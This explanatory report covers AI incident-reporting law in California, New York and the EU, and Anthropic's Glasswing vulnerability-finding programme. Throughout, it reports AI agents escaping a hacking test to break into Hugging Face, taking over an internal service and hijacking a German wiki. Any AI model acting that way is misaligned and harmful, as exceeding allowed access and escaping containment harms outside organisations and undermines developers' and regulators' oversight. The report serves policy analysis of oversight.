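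In November the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a long guide to putting the law into practice. It calls SB 53 a critical first step and recommends that California ensure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. It also recommends stronger independent assessment and preparation for AI that fully automates AI research. It argues that some early choices will matter for years, including how officials sort the incident information they receive. One of the writers has since joined OES, and another has joined Anthropic.

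GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September, makes more specific proposals. It would extend compulsory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Serious cases would be investigated independently, developers would have to preserve specified data, and someone would check that they had made the corrections they promised. GovAI also wants more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its operator, which might have helped Hugging Face identify its attacker several days sooner.

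The legislature had not amended the reporting duty by early December 2026, but it had passed a separate bill, SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI risks. Newsom signed it in September, according to the Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney's bill to assess potential AI safety risks*.

On 7 December Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill that would change the reporting duty. According to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the bill would cover the summer's loss-of-control incidents. Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The state would place evaluators inside large developers, and OES could issue emergency orders to contain an incident. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that endorses the bill, adds that it would lower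 the computing threshold tenfold, to 10^25 operations.

Congress could still limit what California does. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a bipartisan draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Nobody had formally introduced the bill when the article was published.

### New York's RAISE Act

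New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act sets a much shorter deadline than California's law. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it had occurred. Hochul said her law was based on California's, and CalMatters reported that legislators would rewrite the act in 2026, largely to match California's language. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it will not apply to incidents in 2026.

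A 72-hour deadline running from OpenAI's discovery on 5 July would have expired on 8 July, three days before the break-in. But the deadline applies only to events the law covers, and to the extent that New York has adopted California's definitions, a developer in OpenAI's position would have the same grounds for not reporting at all. The deadline's starting point also matters. A developer that takes two weeks to determine that an incident has occurred can meet a 72-hour deadline and still report later than one that determines this in a day and then uses most of California's 15 days.

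Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also requires an annual independent audit. A reporting duty alone cannot ensure that incidents a developer has overlooked or misclassified are found, but an auditor might find them.

### Design choices, and the example of aviation

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System collects confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers. It differs from SB 53 on four of the design choices that Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim set out in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*.

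| Choice | SB 53 | Aviation Safety Reporting System |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory or voluntary | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for the public | Voluntary |
| Near misses or harms only | Harm required, except for deception of the developer | Near misses and unsafe conditions |
| Confidential or public | Confidential reports, with an anonymised annual summary | Confidential identities, with many anonymised reports in a public database |
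| Protection from punishment | None for developers; protection from retaliation for some employees | Waiver of penalties for many unintentional violations |

The aviation system grew out of a near miss that too few people heard about. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous chart and clearance and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

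The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots hesitated to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the collection of reports. Its analysts read each report, may call the reporter for details, and then remove anything that identifies the people involved. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. Deliberate violations, crimes and accidents do not qualify. The system has received more than two million reports since 1976 and now receives roughly 100,000 a year.

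Airlines must still report accidents to federal investigators under a separate compulsory system. AI legislation could make the same division, requiring reports of serious events and providing a confidential channel for the rest. GovAI's proposal to pilot safe harbours, which protect those who report early and candidly, would be a step towards this arrangement.

Parts of the aviation model would be hard to copy. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers, so readers would be able to identify the source of a report about 1,200 agents escaping a hacking test even if it gave no name. AI engineers, unlike pilots, would often be reporting their employer's mistakes rather than their own. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they warn the authorities about a serious danger or a breach of the act. It also requires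 large developers to give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, but it does not protect a company from being sued over a near miss it reports.

Voluntary incident reporting by AI developers has been uneven. A Stanford group that tracks AI companies' transparency found that only three of the 13 it studied regularly reported incidents, according to CalMatters. OpenAI and Anthropic published a good deal in 2026, but Mission Local reports that agents linked to OpenAI hijacked a German website in May and that this became public only when Reuters reported it in September.

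### What incident counts can show

Public databases include incidents that companies may not have reported to anyone. Stanford's AI Index, which uses the AI Incident Database, counted 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. This increase doesn't establish that AI became more dangerous.

One reason is that the database relies largely on press reports. Its count therefore rises when journalists take more interest in AI, and it misses failures known only inside a company. The public did not learn of Anthropic's incidents of January and April 2026 until July and August. A count made in June would have omitted them, and a count by date of publication would show a sudden rise in incidents in the summer.

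The total also has to be compared with how much people use AI. If use doubled in a year when incidents rose by 55%, incidents per use would have fallen by about 22%. Nobody has a reliable measure of use across all the systems in the database. The total also counts a fake video of a politician the same as a break-in by hundreds of agents.

Even with two million aviation reports, NASA warns against inferring how common a hazard is from the number of voluntary reports about it, because some people are more likely to report than others. The reports are useful mainly for identifying particular hazards, such as a confusing chart. An AI database can do the same if its entries have enough detail about causes.

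California's first summary will have the opposite weakness. It will come from official reports, but if OES applies the interpretation that Snow gave in August, it will omit the summer's incidents. OES could then report a total of zero for a year in which frontier models broke into several outside organisations.

### How wide the duty should be

The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* favours disclosure and incident reporting over technical requirements and pre-release approvals, because disclosure and reporting leave developers room to experiment. The think tank wants rules to follow "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules. OES has defended the threshold, telling Mission Local that the law was never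 meant to cover every security breach at an AI company.

There is also a practical reason to limit what developers must report. Anthropic searched its own records, flagged more than nine million transcripts for closer review and found only four serious incidents. A law that required developers to report every suspicious event would overwhelm OES with false alarms, and companies afraid of a fine would probably report too much.

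But this is an argument for choosing the trigger well, and physical injury is a poor trigger for software that does most of its damage through computers. A duty to report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to another organisation's systems would have covered the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's four incidents without producing millions of reports. It would also meet the Reason Foundation's test, since the risk is no longer hypothetical. Internal takeovers like the one OpenAI discovered on 5 July need a separate trigger, because once a model reaches an outsider, it is too late to prevent the attack.

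A reporting duty that applies only to frontier developers will miss some incidents. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models, running locally, could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. SB 53 encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving less capable models but does not require it. If someone causes an incident with a model downloaded to their own machine, the developer may never learn of it, and the victim may be the first person able to report it. Matias and Zhang therefore call for independent incident reporting that also covers open models and agents.

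## The EU's duty to report serious incidents

The EU's AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, the kind that OpenAI and Anthropic make. OpenAI told the EU about the Hugging Face intrusion. California did not require OpenAI to report it, and lawyers still disagree about whether the EU did.

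The EU legislated early. In July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. The Act's definition of a serious incident is in Article 3(49), which Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73 serious incident reporting deployer guide* summarises. An AI system's failure has to lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

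- death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU's definition is wider than California's, since property damage can count even if nobody is hurt and the loss is far below $1 billion. But the harm must have happened, so near misses don't count.

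### Article 73: high-risk systems

Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes this duty as an early warning system that helps national authorities spot harmful patterns.

Suppose software that balances an electricity grid fails and does lasting damage to it. The grid operator must tell the provider immediately. The provider must report to the authority in the country concerned as soon as it establishes a link between its software and the damage, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than two days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other serious incidents. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

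The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Before informing the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could hinder a later study of the causes. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures. California's law has no equivalent to most of these rules.

The draft guidance narrows the duty to report breaches of fundamental rights. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that a breach is reportable only if it interferes with those rights significantly and on a large scale. Discrimination by a recruitment tool against a whole group would be reportable, but one unfair rejection probably would not.

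Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* objects that the draft assumes a single system fails once, with a simple path from cause to harm. It warns that interactions between systems can produce cascading or cumulative harm. The July intrusion, in which hundreds of agents shared methods on a message board, is closer to that description than to the draft's assumption.

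Article 73 has little practical effect yet. In 2026 the EU adopted an amendment, the AI Omnibus, that postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit, and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act from the postponed requirements, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it applies to almost nothing until the rules for those systems take effect. The amendment did not change the duties for general-purpose models.

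### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrections. The reports go to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

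"Without undue delay" could mean a day or a month. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, defines it more exactly. The Code is voluntary, and a company may show in other ways that it complies with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets deadlines that largely match those in Article 73, with one important addition.

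| Harm | Article 73 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
| Breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days, or 2 if widespread | 15 days |

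Under the Code, the time limit for reporting a serious incident starts when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company that doesn't know what its agents are doing has no deadline for reporting.

The first report covers the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response, and any recommendations for the authorities. Until the incident is resolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. By then the company must have analysed the root cause, including what the model produced, what led to that output and which safeguards failed. It must also report related patterns from its monitoring, which may include near misses. The company must keep its records of the incident for at least five years.

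These rules address some of the criticism of the American state laws, which do not require developers to explain the cause of an incident. They also suit incidents like the one in July, in which the facts emerged gradually.

For these models, the Commission has published a template for reporting the information that the Code lists. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should make companies more willing to report, although it protects them less than the waiver of penalties that pilots get in the United States. The Commission can still investigate what a report reveals.

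The Code is easier to change than the Act because revising it does not require a vote in the European Parliament. Article 56 requires the AI Office to monitor how well signatories are meeting the Code's aims and, as appropriate, to encourage its review and adaptation, particularly as technical standards emerge. But the Act sets no timetable for revising the Code, and no incident automatically triggers a review.

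### Whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion

The intrusion was a cyberattack, so it fits the Code's five-day category well. It fits the Act's own definition less well, because nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and "serious harm to property" is an awkward description of stolen credentials.

OpenAI realised on 20 July that its models were responsible, so its deadline under the Code was 25 July. It seems to have met that deadline easily. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official who said on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public, which for OpenAI means by 21 July. OpenAI then had to send the AI Office an update by 18 August, four weeks later, if the incident was still unresolved. Anthropic had found its first three incidents by 24 July, so its deadline was 29 July,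 the day before it made them public.

Both companies reported, but that does not show they were required to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting: If We're Lucky* that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

The simplest argument that the incident was reportable is that one of the two models was already on sale. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol is a released product available in Europe, and that its provider has duties under the Act to secure it and report serious incidents. The other was the unreleased research model, and the Article 55 duties apply only once a provider places a model on the market.

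On this reasoning, the duty to report depended on the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, about 35 out of 700. If OpenAI had run the test on the research model alone, Hugging Face could have suffered almost the same attack, but the legal case for a report would have been much weaker. Developers often test their strongest models before release and with safeguards off, so the next incident could easily involve only an unreleased model.

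### The exemption for research

The rival argument starts from Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written for the think tank cep, Küsters concludes that the intrusion likely falls outside the reporting duty. The model was unreleased, the evaluation was internal, and Article 55 covers models on the market, so in his view there was no clear channel for reporting the intrusion to the AI Office. He calls the gap structural because the most demanding tests of a model's abilities happen before release.

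Küsters describes the attacker as a single unreleased model and does not discuss GPT-5.6 Sol, so his conclusion is too strong for this case. His argument is sound for an attack by unreleased models alone, unless one of two replies to it succeeds.

One reply is that Article 2(8) itself does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI had not planned a real-world test, but its agents were operating on another company's real systems. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex (2026) that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment. That is a sensible reading of the law's purpose, but the text does not mention accidental escapes.

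The other reply is that a company can place a model on the market by using it internally. The Commission told MLex that internal use, including tests like these, might count, and that it would judge each incident separately. A recital to the Act gives this some support, though recitals only guide interpretation and create no duties. It excludes purely internal use only where the model is not essential to a product or service for others and people's rights are unaffected. But if every internal test counted as placing a model on the market, the research exemption would cover very little.

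Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that case-by-case assessment "is not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Commission to state its interpretation as soon as possible, and told MLex that the Act would need updating if a broad reading of the exemption prevailed. As a quicker remedy, Küsters proposes that the Commission use the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a dedicated mechanism to set out how companies should report incidents during testing. Signatories to the Code could agree to report such incidents even though the Code can't override an exemption in the Act.

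It is also hard to say which deadline applies, if any, when a model misbehaves without a concrete consequence. In May, for example, agents linked to OpenAI hijacked a German wiki, but nothing was stolen and no measurable harm had been shown. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the company's leaders knew for weeks before they said anything publicly, and that nobody has spelled out which obligation the filing fell under.

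*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) proposes that developers report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as hacking and biology, or that expose failures of safety and security, whether or not they cause harm. This rule would cover the German wiki and the Hugging Face attack whichever models were involved. The paper also accepts later deadlines for full reports, with a simple notice first where a detailed one would distract staff from containing the problem. The Code already sets deadlines in roughly this way, so the larger change would be to which events it covers.

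### The Commission's inquiries

The reporting duty had been in force for almost a year when OpenAI and Anthropic informed the Commission in July, but the Commission could not yet enforce it. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes that year as a grace period in which companies could work with the AI Office to meet the standards. Senior Commission officials said on 31 July that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

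The Commission's powers took effect two days later, on 2 August. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 93 also lets it request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, understated these powers when he told MLex that the AI Office cannot keep a model off the European market. His doubt about whether a restriction would work if the model stayed available online is more persuasive.

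The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their Article 55 duties. The Commission later confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, so they went beyond the summer's incidents.

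In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating the two companies over the hacks. Both had already supplied documents voluntarily. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the AI Office sent its requests after judging these documents insufficient. The requests covered outside evaluation, the monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

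The exact date of the requests about the incidents is unclear. Later coverage dates them to October, but some of the October reports may describe the letters of 24 August.

By late November, four months after the first disclosures, the Commission was still asking both companies for basic information, such as how many incidents there had been (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked where the incidents had affected the EU, how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices, and about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

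Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. As of 6 December, the Commission had announced no formal investigation of either company and no finding against them.

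The intrusion took place three weeks before the Commission could fine these providers, so a fine for conduct in July alone may be hard to justify. A case may have to focus on what the companies did, or failed to do, from 2 August onwards.

### How quickly the system worked

The table counts days from 11 July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

| Date (2026) | Step | Days after the break-in |
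|---|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its models were responsible | 9 |
| By 21 July | OpenAI informs the Commission | 10 at most |
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin | 22 |
| 24 August | First formal requests to AI companies | 44 |
| 14 October | Press report of requests to OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks | 95 |
| 4 December | Press report that formal investigations are in preparation | 146 |
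| 6 December | Still no decision | 148 |

OpenAI reported quickly once it knew what had happened. The Commission was much slower. It sent its first formal request 34 days after OpenAI's public statement, and after another 102 days the press was reporting only that formal investigations were in preparation. METR and Redwood Research, which needed no legal powers, published their findings two days after the AI Office sent its first letters.

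The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI invited the investigators in, while the Commission has to build a case that could withstand a legal challenge. The Commission also had no enforcement powers for the first 22 days. The delay did not prolong the attack, because OpenAI had already stopped the test. But a regulator that takes months to establish the facts cannot quickly warn other developers or check that a company has made its promised corrections.

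Staffing probably explains part of the delay. The Next Web reported that the unit responsible for enforcement had 36 people when its powers began, and the AI Office was questioning more than 30 companies at once. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October the Commission faced criticism within the EU over the pace of enforcement and the resources for it. In November, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and others backed an open letter to EU leaders requesting staff and tools to verify what companies report, such as their computing use and test results.

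A faster regulator could not have stopped the attack, because the report arrived after it was over. The best chance of an earlier report was on 5 July, when OpenAI discovered the takeover of its internal service. If that counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code's five-day limit for reporting it ended on 10 July, the day before the break-in. But the Code does not clearly cover a breach confined to a developer's own network during a test, and in July the AI Office could not have ordered OpenAI to stop.

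## Project Glasswing and the backlog of unfixed software flaws

Defenders can also use the kind of hacking ability that OpenAI's agents used against Hugging Face, to find and fix flaws in their own software before an attacker finds them. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing for this purpose on 7 April 2026, giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had not released this model to the public because it could find flaws and build working attacks with little human help. Anthropic also used its own models to search open-source software. By November this search had produced almost 38,000 possible flaws, and maintainers had released fixes for 629.

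### Who has access, and how a finding becomes a report

The launch partners Anthropic named include Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more. According to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, these come from more than 15 countries, include power, water and telecoms companies and healthcare providers, and must each meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

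Anthropic has since replaced Mythos Preview with newer versions, which it also limits to vetted organisations. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Mythos 5 was unavailable for a time, until the US government approved its return to a set of American organisations. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its programme for verified security professionals and created three tiers of access.

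The partners mostly search their own code. By June they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two grades. Anthropic reported that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Outsiders can't check most of this. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German analysis of the project, points out that flaws which Microsoft or Cisco finds and quietly fixes in its own products never appear in the public record, which covers only the open-source search.

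Anthropic (2026) describes the process for open-source software on its public dashboard. Claude first produces a candidate, which is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce the problem, judges whether it is real and how serious it is, and writes a report for the maintainer. Anthropic prioritizes critical and high-severity flaws. It also sends some findings to maintainers without this check, partly because some maintainers asked to see everything.

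The dashboard includes a ledger with an entry for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. At first the entry shows only a date and a hash, a string of characters computed from the details of the flaw. The hash does not reveal those details, so outsiders can count the flaws without learning where they are. Anthropic adds a status and severity ratings when it sends the report, and names the project and the type of flaw when the disclosure period ends. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic has not altered them.

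### What the numbers show

The dashboard's figures for 2 November show how many findings had reached each stage.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude produced a candidate | 37,966 |
| An outside firm reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firm judged it to be real | 6,009 |
| The maintainer received a report | 5,087 (1,862 after outside review, 3,225 directly from Anthropic) |
| The maintainer replied | 3,635 |
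| The maintainer released a patch | 629 |
| Users installed the patch | Not recorded |

A week later, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck published a harsh review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which counted only 217 ledger entries with the status "fixed". *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) states that maintainers had received reports of 4,866 more, and that Anthropic had yet to report another 193. The remaining entries were duplicates or findings that Anthropic had withdrawn. So about 4% of the reported flaws (217 of 5,083) had the status "fixed". VulnCheck also compared the 217 with all 37,966 candidates, which gives 0.57%, but most of those candidates are suspicions that no outside firm has examined.

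The 4% figure is probably too low. Anthropic counts 629 patches, or 12% of reports, including fixes by maintainers who never replied. Cornelißen found that the 217 are a subset of the 629. The gap may exist because Anthropic withholds full details for up to 45 days after a patch, which could make the ledger lag behind. The choice of count affects the trend even more. VulnCheck found only 15 more fixes between early September and November. Over the same period, the count on Anthropic's dashboard rose by about 208, from the 421 patches that Garrity (2026) recorded in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* to 629.

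Many of the reports were also recent. The ledger grew from about 2,300 reported or fixed flaws in early September to 5,083 in November, so more than half had been there for two months or less. Under the 90-day deadline then in force, a maintainer who received a report in early October had until January to fix the flaw.

But recently reported flaws don't account for the whole backlog. A message on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) quotes the dashboard from 22 May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches. Even if all 629 patches released by November were for flaws in that group, about 60% of the group would still have had no patch after five months. The true share could be somewhat lower if Anthropic later withdrew some of the 1,596 as duplicates or errors. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the share of each month's reported flaws that maintainers had patched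 after 30, 90 and 180 days.

Anthropic had not answered a request for comment when Poireault's article appeared. On its dashboard, Anthropic calls the number of patches "only a lagging indicator of progress", because patches take a long time to create, and says that human review limits how many flaws it can report. This is a fair answer to the complaint about recent reports, but it doesn't address the one about old reports. On 16 November Anthropic acknowledged that it had still not disclosed some serious flaws that had passed its 90-day deadline.

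Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same flaw as another of Anthropic's own findings. The number of duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, which VulnCheck's Garrity misread as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. The actual explanation is hardly better for maintainers, since Anthropic had already sent them many of these duplicates as separate reports.

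### One flaw on its way to users

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free data-transfer program that companies build into operating systems, phones and cars. In May he reported that Mythos Preview had searched curl's code and produced five findings, which reached him labelled "confirmed". Hours of checking showed that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a low-severity vulnerability.

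The people who had to fix this flaw first had to check that it was real. Outside firms can do some of that checking, and they confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. But that rate counts a flaw as real even if someone has already reported it, or if the maintainer sees no reason to fix it because attackers can't normally reach the code. It also covers only about one candidate in six.

Maintainers have more to sort out when reports skip this review. Stenberg said in November that he had received 45 reports from Anthropic through Glasswing. VulnCheck, which attributes the reports to Anthropic's newer scanning service, says curl had published 34 of them: 19 rejected as not being vulnerabilities, six confirmed as low-severity flaws and nine not yet assessed.

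Once checking was done, curl's maintainers had to write a fix for the one real flaw, test that it didn't break the many programs that depend on curl, and include it in a new version. The dashboard doesn't separate these steps, but across all projects, most reported flaws are still at one of them. Maintainers had replied to 71% of reports and released patches for 12%. Most maintainers are clearly reading their reports, so more reminders are unlikely to help much.

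A new release of curl doesn't protect the person using the phone or the car until the manufacturer includes it in an update and the owner installs that update. Anthropic notes that a patch on its dashboard may not be widely installed. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that, according to Moody's, even vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting typically take three months to patch.

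Companies also face a shortage of people. In June, their security response teams were telling VulnCheck that they were overwhelmed with reports. But a company like Oracle can move paid engineers onto the problem, while volunteers have limited free time.

### The growth in recorded flaws

Glasswing accounts for a small part of the increase in known flaws. The French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but its review linked only 442 of the year's CVE entries, about 0.5%, to Anthropic. The security journalist Brian Krebs reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October 2026 than in any previous full year. Microsoft also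 attributes the volume to language models.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published in September, examines whether attacks were rising as well, using statistics on disclosed flaws and on those that attackers had exploited. The figures below are from Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026).

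| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| All disclosures | Less than half the August figure at the start of 2026 | 10,740 in August 2026 |
| High-risk disclosures | 131 in January 2026 | 350 in August 2026 |
| Exploited flaws, monthly average | 10.5 in 2025 | 18 in January–August 2026 |
| Zero-days, monthly average | 8 in 2025 | 11 in January–August 2026 |

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before the supplier has a fix. Zero-days grew by about 38%, while exploited flaws overall grew by about 71%. Much of the growth therefore seems to come from flaws that suppliers had already fixed or disclosed, which makes delays in installing fixes more harmful.

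Google also found a smaller share of low-risk flaws and more that allow remote code execution, meaning that an attacker can run programs on someone else's machine over a network. Kovacs (2026) reports in SecurityWeek that flaws discovered by AI were more likely to allow this. High-risk flaws still made up only 3% of disclosures in August.

Google's comparison shows what changed as AI tools spread, but it can't show how much of the change AI caused. Google attributes the rise in high-risk flaws to a wider range of affected suppliers and to suppliers that disclose many flaws at once.

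According to Clubic, the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, which suggests that about 98 or 99 flaws in every 100 can wait. But even if that share stays constant, the number of urgent repairs grows as more flaws are recorded. At 1.4%, the fewer than 50,000 flaws recorded in 2025 would include fewer than 700 exploited ones, while 100,000 flaws would include about 1,400.

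Both calculations need some caution. A total of 1,400 newly exploited flaws a year is well over 100 a month, far more than the 18 in Google's figures, so the two sources must be using different criteria. Both figures count flaws rather than attacks, and criminals may use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands. Attackers have also had less time to exploit flaws recorded in October than those recorded in January, and maintainers have had less time to fix them.

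VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of Anthropic's 442 flaws, or 0.45%, and argued that the danger had been overstated. One of the two was a critical flaw in Ghost, a publishing platform, that let strangers read a site's database. But exploitation would also be rare if Glasswing were working, because the project aims to fix flaws before attackers know of them, so the low rate doesn't show whether the other flaws were harmless or were dangerous but fixed in time.

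### Attempts to reduce the backlog

AI-written patches are the most direct attempt to speed up repairs. Anthropic includes a patch or a temporary workaround with its reports where it can. In October it also launched OSS Scanner, a free service that periodically searches the code of open-source projects that sign up. The scanner's reports include proposed fixes, according to *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026). Anthropic's *Claude Security*, a related product, drafts a patch for each validated flaw for a person to approve.

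A good draft patch saves a maintainer from writing one. The maintainer still has to understand and test the change, and a faulty patch to a program like curl could cause problems on many machines. Anthropic's dashboard counts the patches that maintainers release but not how many began as Claude's drafts. The share of drafts that maintainers accept and the time the drafts save them would be better evidence of how much Claude's drafts help.

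Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that staff and contractors had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. Projects that join OSS Scanner can get findings without waiting for that review, but they have to separate the real flaws from the false alarms themselves. This may suit a project with paid security staff, but it could make the backlog worse for a small volunteer project.

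Another approach is to send fewer reports and check each one more carefully. Cornelißen's site runs a small AI search of this kind. It has reported 120 findings to 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He is promoting his own work, and 15 projects are too few to show what would happen across 680. Still, his results suggest that maintainers act on reports they can trust. Anthropic already agrees on a manageable pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports.

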